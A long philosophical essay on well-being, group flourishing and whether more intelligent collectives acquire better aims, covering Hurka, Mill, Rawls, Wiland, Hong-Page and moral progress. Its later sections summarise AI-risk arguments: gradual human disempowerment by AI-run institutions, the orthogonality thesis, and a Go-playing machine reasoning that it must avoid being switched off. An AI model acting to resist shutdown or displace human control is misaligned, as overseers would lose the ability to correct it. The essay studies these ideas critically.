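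Perfectionists explain why knowledge and achievement belong on such a list. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy*, they have traditionally identified a good life with the development of human nature. On this view, reasoning is essential to human nature, so developing it is good for its own sake. Thomas Hurka (*Perfectionism*, 1993) gives intrinsic value to beliefs and actions that embody rationality. He can answer the puzzle of trivial truths because he ranks a belief higher if it is general and explains many others. He likewise ranks an aim higher if it reaches far ahead and organises many smaller aims.

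By this standard, Marta's grandmother did well. For forty years she aimed to keep a shop going, and that aim organised thousands of smaller ones, such as deciding which customers to trust with credit. Marta has few aims like that, and the intelligence of her institutions doesn't make up for that because she isn't the one exercising it.

Perfectionists needn't object every time people hand over a task, though. An older version of the encyclopedia's entry explains that different people do best by developing different parts of their nature, and that some should concentrate on art and others on theoretical study. If Marta spent her free hours learning the cello or studying astronomy, her life might be better than her grandmother's by Hurka's standard.

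One can also doubt that developing a capacity is good just because the capacity is essential to being human. *Prudential Perfectionism* responds by judging people as "valuers" instead of as humans. On that version, it might matter little that Marta can't explain her medicines, as long as she cares about things and thinks about which of them are worth caring about.

Hurka has argued against the notions of well-being and "good for", so in 1993 he claimed that a life like the grandmother's contains more that is good, not that it was better for her. In his later book *The Best Things in Life*, however, he often describes the best things as benefits to the person who has them, according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

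### Intelligence as part of a good life

A hedonist can also find something wrong with Marta's life. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill argued that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity. He said we should compare two pleasures by asking people who know both. If nearly all of them would choose one even though it brings more discontent, and wouldn't give it up for any amount of the other, it is the higher pleasure. He thought such people clearly prefer pleasures that use their higher faculties, so he held that it is better to be a dissatisfied Socrates than a satisfied fool.

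Mill also thought most people would lose the capacity for higher pleasures if they didn't use it. If he was right, the contentment Marta and her neighbours report would prove little, because they no longer know both kinds of pleasure. Eventually, a country like theirs could have no one left who was qualified to judge what it had lost.

The judges in Mill's test may not be fair, because people who have spent years learning to enjoy difficult music have a reason to believe the effort was worth it. And if one pleasure is better than another that is equally intense and lasts equally long, something besides pleasure seems to make it better. Mill may then be closer to Hurka than to ordinary hedonism.

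In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls made a more modest claim, which he called the Aristotelian principle. Other things equal, people enjoy using their abilities, and enjoy it more the more developed or complex those abilities are. Someone who can play both chess and draughts will usually prefer chess. This is a claim about what people enjoy, not about what is good, and Rawls allowed for exceptions. He imagined an intelligent man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass, and accepted that if this really is the man's nature, a good life for him would be spent counting grass.

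If Rawls's principle is true, a society that leaves its members nothing difficult to do removes a major source of enjoyment, which should worry even a hedonist. The evidence is mixed. Heylighen and Bernheim found that education doesn't predict life satisfaction within a country, though we would expect it to if using a trained mind made people much happier. But schooling is a poor measure of how much people use their abilities, because many educated people have dull jobs and many people who left school early have absorbing hobbies.

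Mill and Rawls give a reason to care about how a group becomes more intelligent. A network that teaches its nurses to help solve puzzling cases gives them something worth doing. They would not get this from following a script, even if the network were just as accurate and its patients did equally well.

### Aristotelian and Buddhist accounts

For Aristotle, flourishing is activity in accordance with virtue over a complete life, so someone who slept through life could not flourish, even if their dreams were pleasant. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this view with Buddhist traditions, which treat flourishing as liberation from craving and misperception rather than the accumulation of good experiences.

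An Aristotelian would object that Marta does too little. A Buddhist might be more worried that her country's institutions, by satisfying every desire before she notices it, will strengthen her habit of craving, so that she suffers badly when something finally goes wrong. A Buddhist could also accept a much simpler life than most Aristotelians would want for her. Laukkonen and colleagues note that if enough people gave up their attachment to material things, economic progress and innovation might slow. A society could then become less capable while its members flourished more.

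But neither would accept the institutions' understanding as a substitute for Marta's. An agency can settle her disputes, but it cannot be brave or just for her, or free her from craving by seeing the world clearly on her behalf. The choice between such accounts depends on whose values should decide.

### Whether a group can fare well

The discussion so far has considered only how well people's lives go. But we also say that something is good for a family, a team or a company, and perhaps a more capable institution is itself better off. *What Is Group Well-Being?* (Wiland, 2022) describes four ways a group's well-being might be related to that of its members.

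According to eliminativism, groups have no well-being. Wiland finds this plausible for a crowd waiting for a Walmart to open. Each person could be better or worse off, but it is hard to see how the crowd could be.

According to reductive views, a group's well-being is a mathematical function of its members' well-being alone. Adding up the members' well-being favours huge groups, since 100 billion people at 1 each have a higher total than a billion people at 90 each. Averaging avoids this but has its own problem, which Wiland illustrates with an example from Ben Bradley. In a version with numbers added, one group has 100 people at 5 each, and another has 99 unhappy people at 1 each and a man called George at 500. The second group's average is 5.99, so it counts as better off, although everyone except George would be better off in the first.

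According to partial views, members' well-being counts, but so does something else, such as whether the group achieves its mission. Two theatre companies could be equally well off if one had happier actors and the other put on better plays. Tyler VanderWeele's detailed account of community flourishing is a view of this type. *Human Flourishing from a Complex Adaptive System Perspective* (Lomas, Snower and colleagues, 2026) explains that his account includes the members' well-being, but also good relationships, capable leaders, healthy practices, a common mission and a sense of belonging.

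According to independent views, a group's well-being does not depend directly on its members' well-being. Wiland imagines a firm that is better off the more widgets it makes. A plague would harm both the firm and its workers, but it would harm the firm only because sick workers make fewer widgets. He thinks a view like this may be true of for-profit corporations, and that different views may be true of different kinds of group.

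These views have different implications for Marta's country. On an independent view, its institutions may be flourishing regardless of how its people fare. On a partial view, the institutions' success could make up for some loss to the people. On a reductive view or eliminativism, only the people's lives matter, so the answer depends on the dispute about pleasure, desire and the rest.

We can't learn from any of the four how much a hospital network's patients matter, because patients aren't usually members of the network. On a reductive view, the network's well-being would depend on that of its doctors, nurses and porters, but not on that of the people they treat. So even a good theory of group well-being would leave out much of what we want to know about a hospital.

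Wiland also asks whether members can be better off just because their group is. In American college cross-country races, each team has seven runners, but only the fastest five count toward the team's score. Suppose the sixth runners on two teams finish in the same time, want the same team to win and are equally pleased when it does. Wiland finds it plausible that the one on the winning team still benefits more.

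Even if a person and her group each benefit when the other does better, a small success need not grow without limit. In Wiland's example, a discovery raises your well-being from 50 to 60, or 20%. A tenth of your department's well-being depends on yours, so it rises by 2%, from 500 to 510. A tenth of yours depends on the department's, so you gain another 0.2%, which takes you to 60.1. Each round adds only a hundredth as much as the one before, so you end up at about 60.1.

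### Well-being without consciousness

Most people who doubt that groups have well-being do so because groups don't feel anything. Takahashi (2026), in *Group well-being and the consciousness requirement*, accepts for the sake of argument that no group is conscious but argues that organised groups can have well-being anyway.

The main argument applies theories of individual well-being to groups. On a simple desire theory, anything that has desires is better off when they are satisfied. Companies and charities have aims, which they set through decision procedures whose results can differ from what any member wants. Many philosophers also think a state is a desire if it plays the right role in guiding behaviour, regardless of what its bearer is made of. If so, a company can have desires and do well by satisfying them. Similarly, on objective list theories that include achievement, groups can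 do well by achieving things. Takahashi concludes that groups have well-being on most theories, except those that require felt experience.

Perfectionists can extend their theory to groups too. In *The Good Life & Group Agents*, Patterson (2025) argues that what is good for a group agent involves its capacity to realise its "narrative self-identity" through autonomous action.

Takahashi's example of a pay rise suggests that a group's well-being can differ from its members'. If a company raises salaries and dividends for no good reason, its employees and shareholders all gain, but we might still call the decision bad for the company.

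Takahashi sets out an objection from Adam Lovett and Stefan Riedener, who hold that organisations have no welfare because welfare requires consciousness. They think that knowledge or a project may benefit someone only if that person endorses having it, and that endorsing may itself be a conscious state. Takahashi replies with the case of Ian, who spends 60 of his 75 years in a vegetative state and loses even the capacity for consciousness. We can still say that his life as a whole was unfortunate. So perhaps a thing can have well-being if it is capable of consciousness or if one of its parts has well-being. Ian's life has conscious periods as parts, and a company has people as parts. This weaker requirement still rules out a stone, which meets neither condition.

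An individualist can answer that Ian's conscious years were all his, whereas nobody has the company's experiences. Wayne Sumner, whom Wiland quotes, says that groups "have no interests to be promoted beyond those of individuals". The pay rise doesn't refute this, because "bad for the company" may just mean that the company will have less money for future staff and owners, or that it is now a worse company in the way that a blunt knife is a worse knife.

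The wider debate about whether welfare requires consciousness is still open. Bradford (2023), in *Consciousness and Welfare Subjectivity*, argues that nobody should insist on this requirement without a compelling reason. Veit, in *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?*, defends the requirement for AI systems, arguing that dropping it has stranger implications than keeping it.

A simple example supports the individualist view of groups. Suppose a chess club's rules commit it to lasting for ever, but its members all lose interest and close it. On a simple desire theory, the club has suffered a loss, but it is hard to believe there is anything to regret if nobody misses it. Takahashi, who is inclined to give groups only partial moral status, could accept most of this. So even if groups have well-being, it probably shouldn't count for much against the well-being of people.

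Other philosophers understand group flourishing as doing what the group is for. Beverley and Hurley (2025), in *How Group Lives Go Well*, hope this can explain the value of a life like Jessica's. She is an early campaigner for women's rights who suffers a great deal and dies before anything changes. Later campaigners succeed and remember her struggle as a milestone. Her life went badly for her, but it contributed to a group that eventually did well. This seems right about Jessica, but we admire her contribution because women's rights are worth having. A charity that has become a front for laundering money may also do well at what it is now for, but a member's sacrifices for that would add nothing of value to her life.

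### When a group needs members with vices

A group may reason better because some of its members reason badly. Open for Debate's *How should we lead our intellectual lives?* (2024) gives the example of closed-mindedness, particularly the habit of looking for evidence that favours what one already believes. A closed-minded person misses truths and holds on to mistakes. But when closed-minded people disagree, each position gets a defender who is good at noticing evidence for it and a critic good at noticing evidence against it.

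Suppose one consultant is convinced that a patient has an infection, and another is convinced that the patient's immune system is attacking her body. Each orders tests that the other would not have thought of, and a fair-minded head of department weighs the results and finds the right treatment. Without a fair-minded head, this could easily go wrong. If both consultants had favoured infection, they would have made each other more certain. Consultants who disagree may also stop listening to each other if they are very biased.

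The patient is clearly better off, so on the flourishing view this is probably an improvement. The consultants may enjoy the fight, so a hedonist might see no loss to them. But they are worse off in one respect by Hurka's standard, because their closed-mindedness deprives them of knowledge. The group does well partly because two of its members don't flourish, at least intellectually, which conflicts with the closing line of Open for Debate, "We flourish together, or not at all".

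A hospital could try to get the benefit of stubbornness without the vice by asking open-minded doctors to argue for one side, as barristers do. That would be better for the doctors, although someone who doesn't believe her own case may search less hard for evidence. If assigning sides works nearly as well, the hospital has no good reason to rely on stubborn people.

### A society with nobody in it

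In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom imagines a future in which minds run on computers and compete for work. Hiring a specialised program for arithmetic, language or planning becomes cheaper than having the skill oneself, so the minds hand over one ability after another. The most efficient arrangement might contain no conscious minds at all. Such a society would be technologically advanced, with structures more intricate and intelligent than anything that exists today, but it would contain no one who could benefit from them.

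Such a society could solve more problems than ours, store more information and choose between more courses of action. On the flourishing view, it would still not be an improvement, because it would contain no lives that could go better. Bostrom presents this society as a possible result of unguided evolution, not as a forecast.

The case also tests the idea that groups have well-being of their own. The society's companies could still have and achieve aims, so anyone who thinks consciousness is irrelevant to well-being would have to accept that the society might be flourishing. Takahashi's weaker requirement avoids this result, since nothing in the society would be conscious or have a conscious part. Most people will find it very hard to believe that such a society could flourish, which is a good reason to keep some link between well-being and consciousness.

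Someone who thinks knowledge is valuable for its own sake, even if no one is aware of it, could still find something good in Bostrom's society. But a library that nobody will ever read is a strange thing to want for its own sake, and better books don't seem to make it less strange.

### Institutions that no longer need people

Marta's country still has people in it, and its institutions treat them well. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that this would last. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well largely because they depended on them. Businesses need workers and customers. In the United States, workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, which has given them a reason to educate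 people and extend political rights. Harmful ideologies have tended to die out when they ruined the communities that believed in them.

If AI replaced people in most of these roles, those pressures would weaken. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to "rentier states", which live mainly on income such as oil revenue. Such states depend less on taxes, so they have less reason to listen to their citizens. An AI-run police force might also never refuse an order. This could happen without any machine rebelling, because companies and governments that kept people in charge would lose out to competitors that didn't.

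Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable, or even get richer, but have less and less say over what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to get food, land or energy because machines can use the same resources more profitably. Everyone should agree that absolute disempowerment is terrible, whatever their account of a good life. Relative disempowerment is harder to judge. A hedonist may see nothing wrong with it while the comfort lasts. Someone who wants to help shape the future would have that desire frustrated, and a perfectionist would say that people have lost some of the most demanding aims they could have. Kulveit and colleagues call it an enormous loss of human potential even if the quality of life never falls below today's.

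Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that they describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition. In their account, each change reinforces the next, whereas in history people have also organised, resisted and reversed course. How people interpret a technology can matter as much as what it does, as when a rumour that a bank is failing makes it fail. Jedlička therefore expects conflict and sudden turns, some of which might happen before the most advanced AI arrives, because people expect it to arrive.

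Kulveit and colleagues ask why people wouldn't notice and stop the process. They answer that protecting people in one area can weaken them in another. For example, if the government taxed AI companies and gave everyone an income, people would depend on the government for money while the government no longer depended on them for taxes.

Jedlička is right that the slide is unlikely to be smooth, and dependence isn't the only thing that keeps institutions decent. Norway earns a lot from oil and remains a strong democracy, probably because it was one before it found the oil. But people have usually resisted by striking, refusing orders or withholding taxes, and these methods work only against institutions that need their labor, obedience or money. Resistance is therefore much more likely to succeed early, while companies still need workers and governments still need taxpayers.

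This gives even a hedonist a reason to care how much Marta and her neighbours can do for themselves. Her life may be pleasanter than her grandmother's, but her grandmother could close the shop or object at a council meeting. If Marta's institutions began to treat her badly, she would have no meeting where she could object and nothing she could withhold in protest.

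## Whether more intelligent collectives come to have better aims

Marta would have less to fear from her country's institutions if they tended to acquire better aims as they became more intelligent. A society could then pursue capability and expect better aims to follow. If intelligence has no such effect, a society could become very good at solving problems while its aims stayed as bad as those of the insurer that refused to cover sick people.

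### The argument for convergence

The argument that intelligence improves aims has three premises:

1. There are moral truths, which hold whatever anyone happens to want.
2. A sufficiently intelligent agent discovers them.
3. An agent that discovers them is moved to act on them.

If all three are true, intelligent agents converge on good aims whatever aims they started with. *Against Coercion* (2026) applies this idea to AI, arguing that if moral truths are real in the way mathematical truths are, a future AI that is a genuine moral agent will adopt them whether or not its designers want it to. But Häggström (2021) points out in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that it is not enough for moral truths to be real, and he calls the three claims together a "tall order".

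Philosophers dispute every part of this argument. Simon Blackburn, whom Häggström cites, doubts that talk of moral reality adds anything, though he is as certain as any realist that it is wrong to stomp on babies. Others accept that there are moral truths but doubt that intelligence finds them. Finding them might depend more on sympathy than on cleverness, or evolution might have given us moral feelings that helped our ancestors reproduce but have little to do with the truth. Others deny that moral knowledge has to motivate anyone. An insurance manager may know that it is wrong to refuse cover to a sick child and still refuse it to get her bonus.

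In a 2009 survey of philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers, 56% accepted or leaned towards moral realism, but only 35% favoured the view that moral judgments motivate by themselves. Someone who gives each of the argument's three premises a 60% chance of being true, and treats them as independent, should give a 22% chance that all three are true.

To act on a moral truth, a group also needs members who are able to act together. Every director of the insurance company might want to cover sick children, but the company might still refuse because a competitor that didn't cover them could charge less.

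A defender of the view that more intelligent groups have better aims can settle for a weaker claim, that capability and wisdom tend to rise together. This would follow if intelligence made a group somewhat more likely to notice moral truths, and noticing them made it somewhat more likely to act on them. The weaker claim would be enough for most practical purposes, and we can look for evidence about it.

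Even if the strict argument succeeds, morally better aims may not be better for us. Häggström recalls a passage in which Bostrom supposes that morality requires producing as much pleasure as possible. A superintelligent AI that acted on this would turn all the matter it could into whatever produces pleasure most efficiently. That would include us, because human brains are not very efficient at producing pleasure. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which the AI would leave the Milky Way to us.

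### The orthogonality thesis

The main alternative to convergence is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final aim. It draws support from David Hume's view that beliefs alone can't motivate action. The belief that it is raining makes someone take an umbrella only if she wants to stay dry. If Hume was right, a group could believe every moral truth without wanting to act on any of them.

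Bostrom argues that the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. An agent might have other desires strong enough to override its moral beliefs, or it might become extremely intelligent without acquiring the beliefs that would motivate it. It might also be so unlike us that it has nothing we would recognise as beliefs and desires.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He illustrates this with Derek Parfit's imaginary man, who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday, and so would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational, but Bostrom points out that the man could still be a superb planner.

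*The domain of orthogonality* objects that if moral truths motivate whoever grasps them, a large share of the combinations of intelligence and aims would be impossible. Bostrom answers that a superb planner might lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp those truths fully. This is easier to believe of a machine than of a society, because among millions of people some will surely have the faculty. The society's aims then depend partly on whether anyone listens to those people.

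*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* accuses some writers on AI of treating bad aims in an intelligent system as likely because they are possible. A highly capable society can adopt monstrous aims, as Germany did under the Nazis, when by 1933 it had won more Nobel prizes in science than any other country. But one case can't show how often this happens. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that intelligence and values are never fully separate in evolved creatures, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. If so, we shouldn't expect a human society to devote itself to something unrelated to human needs, such as making paperclips. However, evolved values include loyalty to one's own side, and many societies have devoted themselves to conquering their neighbours.

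The best reason to expect bad aims to last is that agents judge a new aim by the aims they already have. Suppose the insurer's directors care only about profit, and somebody asks whether they should care about patients' health instead. They will judge the two aims by which brings in more profit, so they will usually keep the one they have. This also answers Nick Land's argument that Gandhi would defeat himself by refusing the intelligence pill. Gandhi can think as hard as he likes about the pill and still reject it because of what he values now.

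Agents sometimes have reason to change their aims. In one of Bostrom's examples, an agent makes keeping its word a final goal so that others will trust it. In one of Häggström's, an AI that wants only paperclips meets a more powerful AI, which threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the first AI starts caring about ecosystems. The more powerful AI also offers 10¹⁷ paperclips in return, so the first AI agrees. The new aim happens to be better in this case, but a powerful agent with worse aims could make the same threat.

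Human groups change their aims more easily than these imaginary agents do. Their members disagree, retire and get replaced, and few groups could state their final aims exactly. So reflection may change what a group wants, though not always for the better. Häggström credits Stuart Armstrong with the idea that agents might settle on any of several sets of aims, though fewer than the orthogonality thesis allows. Two equally intelligent societies could then end up with different aims because they had different starting points.

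### Whether intelligence includes questioning one's aims

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the orthogonality thesis for instrumental intelligence, the skill of reaching a given goal, but doubt it for general intelligence, which includes the ability to step back from a task and ask what matters. An adult playing chess with a small child may realise that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win. Humans revise their goals in this way, so a far more intelligent agent should be able to as well.

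Müller and Cannon criticise the argument that superintelligent AI might destroy us because it could have any goal at all. A common example is a machine that plays Go and works out that it can't win if someone turns it off. They ask why a machine that can work this out would never realise that some things are more important than winning at Go.

Häggström replies that being able to consider a thought is different from being able to accept it. More intelligent people are less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, because the belief is false. If "important" means "important for winning at Go" to this machine, it will consider the thought that other things matter more and reject it as false. He admits that his reply assumes no moral truth would compel the machine to change its mind. Müller and Cannon are right that a general intelligence could question its aims, but whether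 it would then improve them depends on the same three premises as before.

A related claim is that wisdom is just a high enough level of intelligence. Chang calls this the "intelligence-completeness thesis" and rejects it. Its supporters say that a really intelligent agent looks far ahead, considers everyone its actions affect and avoids losses it can't undo, because all of these affect how well it achieves its goals, whatever they are.

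This is partly true. A clever insurer will treat customers well if they can sue or take their business elsewhere. But it has no such reason to treat people well if they can do neither, and those are the people who most need it to have good aims. Chang also appeals to the orthogonality thesis, but this won't persuade supporters of the claim, who already deny that thesis. His other evidence is that AI models have become much more capable in three years but still tend to flatter their users. This suggests capability doesn't automatically remove every fault, though supporters of the claim can say the models are not yet intelligent enough.

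*The Superwisdom Thesis*, an online essay, goes further and describes wisdom as intelligence "fully realized". It argues, among other things, that any sufficiently intelligent system will recognise some patterns as objectively better, as hexagons are better than squares for dividing a surface. But hexagons are better only for someone who wants to enclose space with as little wall as possible. A bee and a prison architect could both use that fact, but neither could learn from it whether to build.

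### Many minds and one standard of success

The arguments so far apply to any intelligent agent, but the political theorist Hélène Landemore offers one that applies only to groups. In *Why the Many Are Smarter than the Few and Why It Matters* (2012), she argues that democracies are more likely to make the right choices than any government by a few, because they include more ways of thinking. She illustrates this with the film *Twelve Angry Men*, in which one juror's vague doubt starts a discussion that leads the whole jury to the right verdict. She thinks giving up some average ability for more variety is often worthwhile, and so favours choosing representatives by lottery.

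She relies on a result from Hong and Page's (2004) *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. They placed 2,000 possible solutions in a circle and gave each a random value from 0 to 100. Each problem solver was a simple program with three numbers from 1 to 12, such as 1, 4 and 11, which determined how many places ahead it checked. It moved whenever it found a higher value and stopped when none of its three checks found one. The next solver then started from there, and the search ended when no solver in the group could improve on the current solution.

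Over 50 trials, groups of the ten individually best solvers reached an average value of 92.6, and groups of ten random solvers reached 94.5. The best solvers tended to look, and therefore get stuck, in similar places. With 20 solvers in each group, the gap shrank, with the best solvers averaging 93.8 and the random solvers 94.7, because the larger groups of best solvers were more varied.

Hong and Page also proved that if the pool of candidates is large enough, a random group of a suitable size will beat an equally large group of the best solvers. The theorem assumes that every solver sometimes gets stuck, that every solution except the best can be improved by at least one solver, and that one solver is better on average than all the others.

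The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, explains the proof with a die. Each face stands for a different solver, and solver one is the best. A group chosen by 50 rolls will almost certainly include all six solvers. If the group is instead the best 50 from 10,000 rolls, it will contain only copies of solver one, since about 1,667 rolls will show a one. The copies all get stuck where the original does, so together they do no better than one of them. Thompson concludes that the theorem is trivial and irrelevant to hiring, since employers don't choose between clones. She also found that it needs an extra assumption, that no two solutions have the same value.

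She reproduced the simulation's results but thinks they show the benefits of randomness. When she built groups to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure, they did worse than the median of 200 random groups. This may show only that the measure is poor, since it counts solvers with the numbers 5, 6, 9 and 9, 5, 6 as completely different, although both look the same distances ahead.

Other critics have reached similar conclusions. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) presents a theorem of the same type in which ability beats diversity, and argues that Landemore's version doesn't meet the conditions it needs. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* replicated the models and found that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that the models are not reliable evidence of when. These criticisms matter for Landemore because her argument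 rests heavily on Hong and Page, as *Democracy isn't that smart* (2017) notes. People who think differently can still plausibly help each other when they get stuck, but that is a much weaker claim than that including more people usually matters more than including more able people.

Hong and Page also assume that all solvers agree about which solutions are better, and this assumption matters more for the question about aims. Suppose a hospital's current plan prevents 50 deaths a year and scores 5 out of 10 for patients' comfort. One doctor thinks of a plan that prevents 70 deaths but scores 4 for comfort. Starting from that plan, a second doctor could find one that prevents 90 deaths and scores 7. If both doctors judge plans by deaths prevented, they will reach this third plan. But if the second doctor cares most about comfort and can veto changes, she will reject the first doctor's plan,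 and they will never find the third, which both would prefer to the current one.

So even if the theorem were as strong as Landemore hopes, it would show only that varied groups are good at reaching an aim they already share. Landemore sets aside what makes a choice right and assumes some standard independent of the vote. She also accepts that majority voting amplifies prejudices that most people share, as the jury theorem implies. If each of 101 independent voters has only a 40% chance of being right about a moral question, the majority has about a 2% chance of being right.

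Ancient Athens is a good test of whether more intelligent collectives have better aims. Landemore cites Josiah Ober's argument that democratic Athens gathered and used information better than rival cities did. Athens also enslaved a large part of its population, who had no vote in the assembly.

### Hearing the people who are harmed

Elizabeth Anderson and Philip Kitcher think moral beliefs improve when the people they harm can challenge them. In *Social Movements, Experiments in Living, and Moral Progress* (2014), Anderson argues that powerful people tend to mistake what suits them for what is right. Argument alone rarely corrects this bias, so the people who suffer from it have to contest it, for example through petitions or revolts. She thinks we can recognise the result as an improvement if it corrects a known bias, even if we don't know the final moral truth. Kitcher, in *Moral Progress*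 (2021), wants moral inquiry to start from the complaints of people who are harmed. He wants representatives of everyone affected to use the best available information and look for a solution that all of them can live with.

The abolition of slavery is a central case for both. Olaudah Equiano, who had been enslaved, published his autobiography in Britain in 1789. In 1792 about 390,000 people signed petitions against the slave trade, which Parliament banned in 1807. Up to 60,000 enslaved people joined a revolt in Jamaica at the end of 1831, and in 1833 Parliament voted to end slavery in most of the empire. It then paid £20 million in compensation to the slave owners and nothing to the people they had enslaved, so even then it listened far more to the owners.

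One could call this a gain in collective intelligence. Defenders of slavery made factual claims, such as that enslaved people were content, and formerly enslaved people could show that these were false. A group that uses what all its members know should solve problems better than one that ignores most of them.

But enslaved people didn't need to discover that slavery was wrong, and the problem wasn't simply that people in power lacked information. Slave owners watched the people they enslaved very closely, and used what they learned to pursue the aims they already had, by preventing escapes and revolts. The change came when more people in Britain began to treat the suffering of the enslaved as a reason to act. That is mainly a gain in inclusion. It would also be a gain in collective intelligence on Pierre Lévy's definition, which includes the recognition of people. On the neutral definition,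 a society can become much more intelligent without becoming more inclusive.

Historians also dispute how much moral argument contributed. Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain ended slavery largely because it had become less profitable. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the slave trade was still paying well when Parliament banned it. If Drescher is right, people gave up something valuable for a moral reason. Even then, one country's history can't show that hearing the victims usually works, since many revolts and petitions have failed.

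### Cooperation among intelligent players

Experiments can vary a group's intelligence deliberately. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019), in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, tested people's abstract reasoning and sorted them into higher- and lower-scoring groups. The members of each group then played repeated games with one another for money. In the main game, players got 48 units each if both cooperated and 25 each if both defected. If only one defected, that player got 50 and the other got 12. After each round there was a 75% chance of another with the same partner.

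A player who cheats a cooperative partner gains 2 units in that round. But if the partner then stops cooperating, the player loses 23 units in each later round, and there are three later rounds on average. Cooperation began at similar rates in the higher-scoring and lower-scoring groups, then became much more common in the higher-scoring ones. Agreeable and conscientious people also cooperated more, but only for a while.

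This is good evidence that intelligent people are better at seeing when cooperation pays, but much weaker evidence about their aims, because the players were all there to earn money. An earlier working paper from the same project reported that the gap disappeared when the chance of another round was only 50%. If the higher-scoring players had cared more about their partners, we would expect some of the gap to remain.

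The games also had no outsiders whom the players could harm. Companies that fix prices play much the same game, in which each could gain briefly by undercutting the others but all do better if none does. Intelligent managers might therefore be better at sustaining a cartel at their customers' expense, just as pairs of people in other experiments have cooperated to lie for money. The study also measured individuals' reasoning, whereas Woolley and colleagues found that a group's performance can depend more on how its members interact.

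### Convergence over history

Michael Huemer thinks history supports convergence. In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skeptics* (2016), he points out that societies all over the world have become more liberal over the past few centuries. Slavery was legal in most of the world in 1800, and the last country to abolish it, Mauritania, did so in 1981. No country let women vote in national elections before 1893, but women can now vote almost everywhere men can. Torture, conquest and open racism have become much less respectable. Genetic evolution is far too slow to explain this, and Huemer argues that cultural habit can't explain why such different cultures moved in the same direction. He concludes that people have gradually been discovering moral truths.

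Nathan Cofnas offers another explanation in *A debunking explanation for moral progress* (2020). Many people support liberal rules out of self-interest. Richer societies are also better at suppressing violence, and people who feel safe find it easier to sympathise with strangers. Neither process requires anyone to discover a moral truth. In *Explaining Historical Moral Convergence* (2020), Jeroen Hopster adds that countries have become more alike in technology and economics, and that they need common norms to cooperate. He also thinks people learn from history and notice inconsistencies in their own views.

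Hopster's last two suggestions may support the claim that intelligence improves aims, even though he rejects Huemer's moral truths. People are reasoning when they notice that their own arguments for liberty apply to others. Someone could therefore hold that more intelligent societies usually become more consistent, and that this usually makes their aims better by standards most of us share, without settling whether those standards are true for everyone.

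We can't tell from the history how much of the change came from intelligence, because wealth, education and trade grew at the same time. We also can't treat two hundred countries as separate tests, because they copied one another and powerful ones imposed their rules, as when the British navy seized other countries' slave ships. The trend may look like progress partly because we judge it by the values it gave us. People now kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, many of them raised in factory farms. If that is a serious wrong, then in one important area much more harm has so far accompanied growing intelligence.

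### What would settle the question

An experiment could separate the effects of intelligence from those of inclusion. Researchers would take several hundred similar groups and train half of them, chosen at random, to solve problems better. Each group would then divide money or unpleasant tasks between its members and outsiders who could neither reward nor punish it. In half the trained groups and half the untrained ones, the outsiders could first explain how each option would affect them.

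If training alone led groups to treat the outsiders better, that would be evidence that intelligence improves aims. If hearing from the outsiders made a difference and training did not, that would support Anderson and Kitcher's account. Training might also improve treatment only in the groups that heard from the outsiders, which would suggest that intelligence improves aims when a group already takes other people's interests seriously. Repeating the experiment with groups that start out hostile to the outsiders would be worthwhile, because these groups should improve too if convergence is right.

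Laboratory experiments lasting a few hours can't show how aims change over a century of politics, so historians would need to look for the same pattern. The most useful cases would be societies that became much better at solving problems without giving more people a say, and societies that gave more people a say while their capability barely changed. Researchers would have to choose the cases before looking at how each society's aims developed, or they could easily pick ones that support the view they already hold.

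A study of this kind could show whether intelligence tends to make groups fairer to people who have no power over them, but researchers would first have to decide what counts as fair. It could not prove that there are moral truths, since groups might all converge on the same mistake.

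## Whose values decide what counts as better

A large gain in collective intelligence can change what a group values, so people before and after the change may disagree about whether it was an improvement. For example, people in a country might once have valued running their own affairs but now value having institutions look after them. They call this progress, though their grandparents' generation would call it a loss.

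Doctors have changed their values in a similar way. When Donald Oken surveyed doctors at a Chicago hospital in 1961, about 90% preferred not to tell patients they had cancer. When Dennis Novack and colleagues asked doctors at another hospital the same questions in the late 1970s, 97% preferred to tell them. Both generations thought they were doing what was best for their patients.

An increase in collective intelligence could be judged by the values people held before it, the values they hold after it, the values they would hold if they thought everything through, or a standard that doesn't depend on what anyone values.

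### Judging by the old values

A group deciding whether to change can only use the values it already has. Judging the change by those values also prevents abuse, since a government could otherwise justify any takeover by making people approve of it afterwards.

But old values can be bad. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) asks whether the past should have a veto over the future, and imagines Americans in 1800 seeing the America of 2000. He thinks abolitionists might be glad that slavery had ended, but most would be disgusted by interracial marriage and might even wonder whether abolition was a good idea if it led to this.

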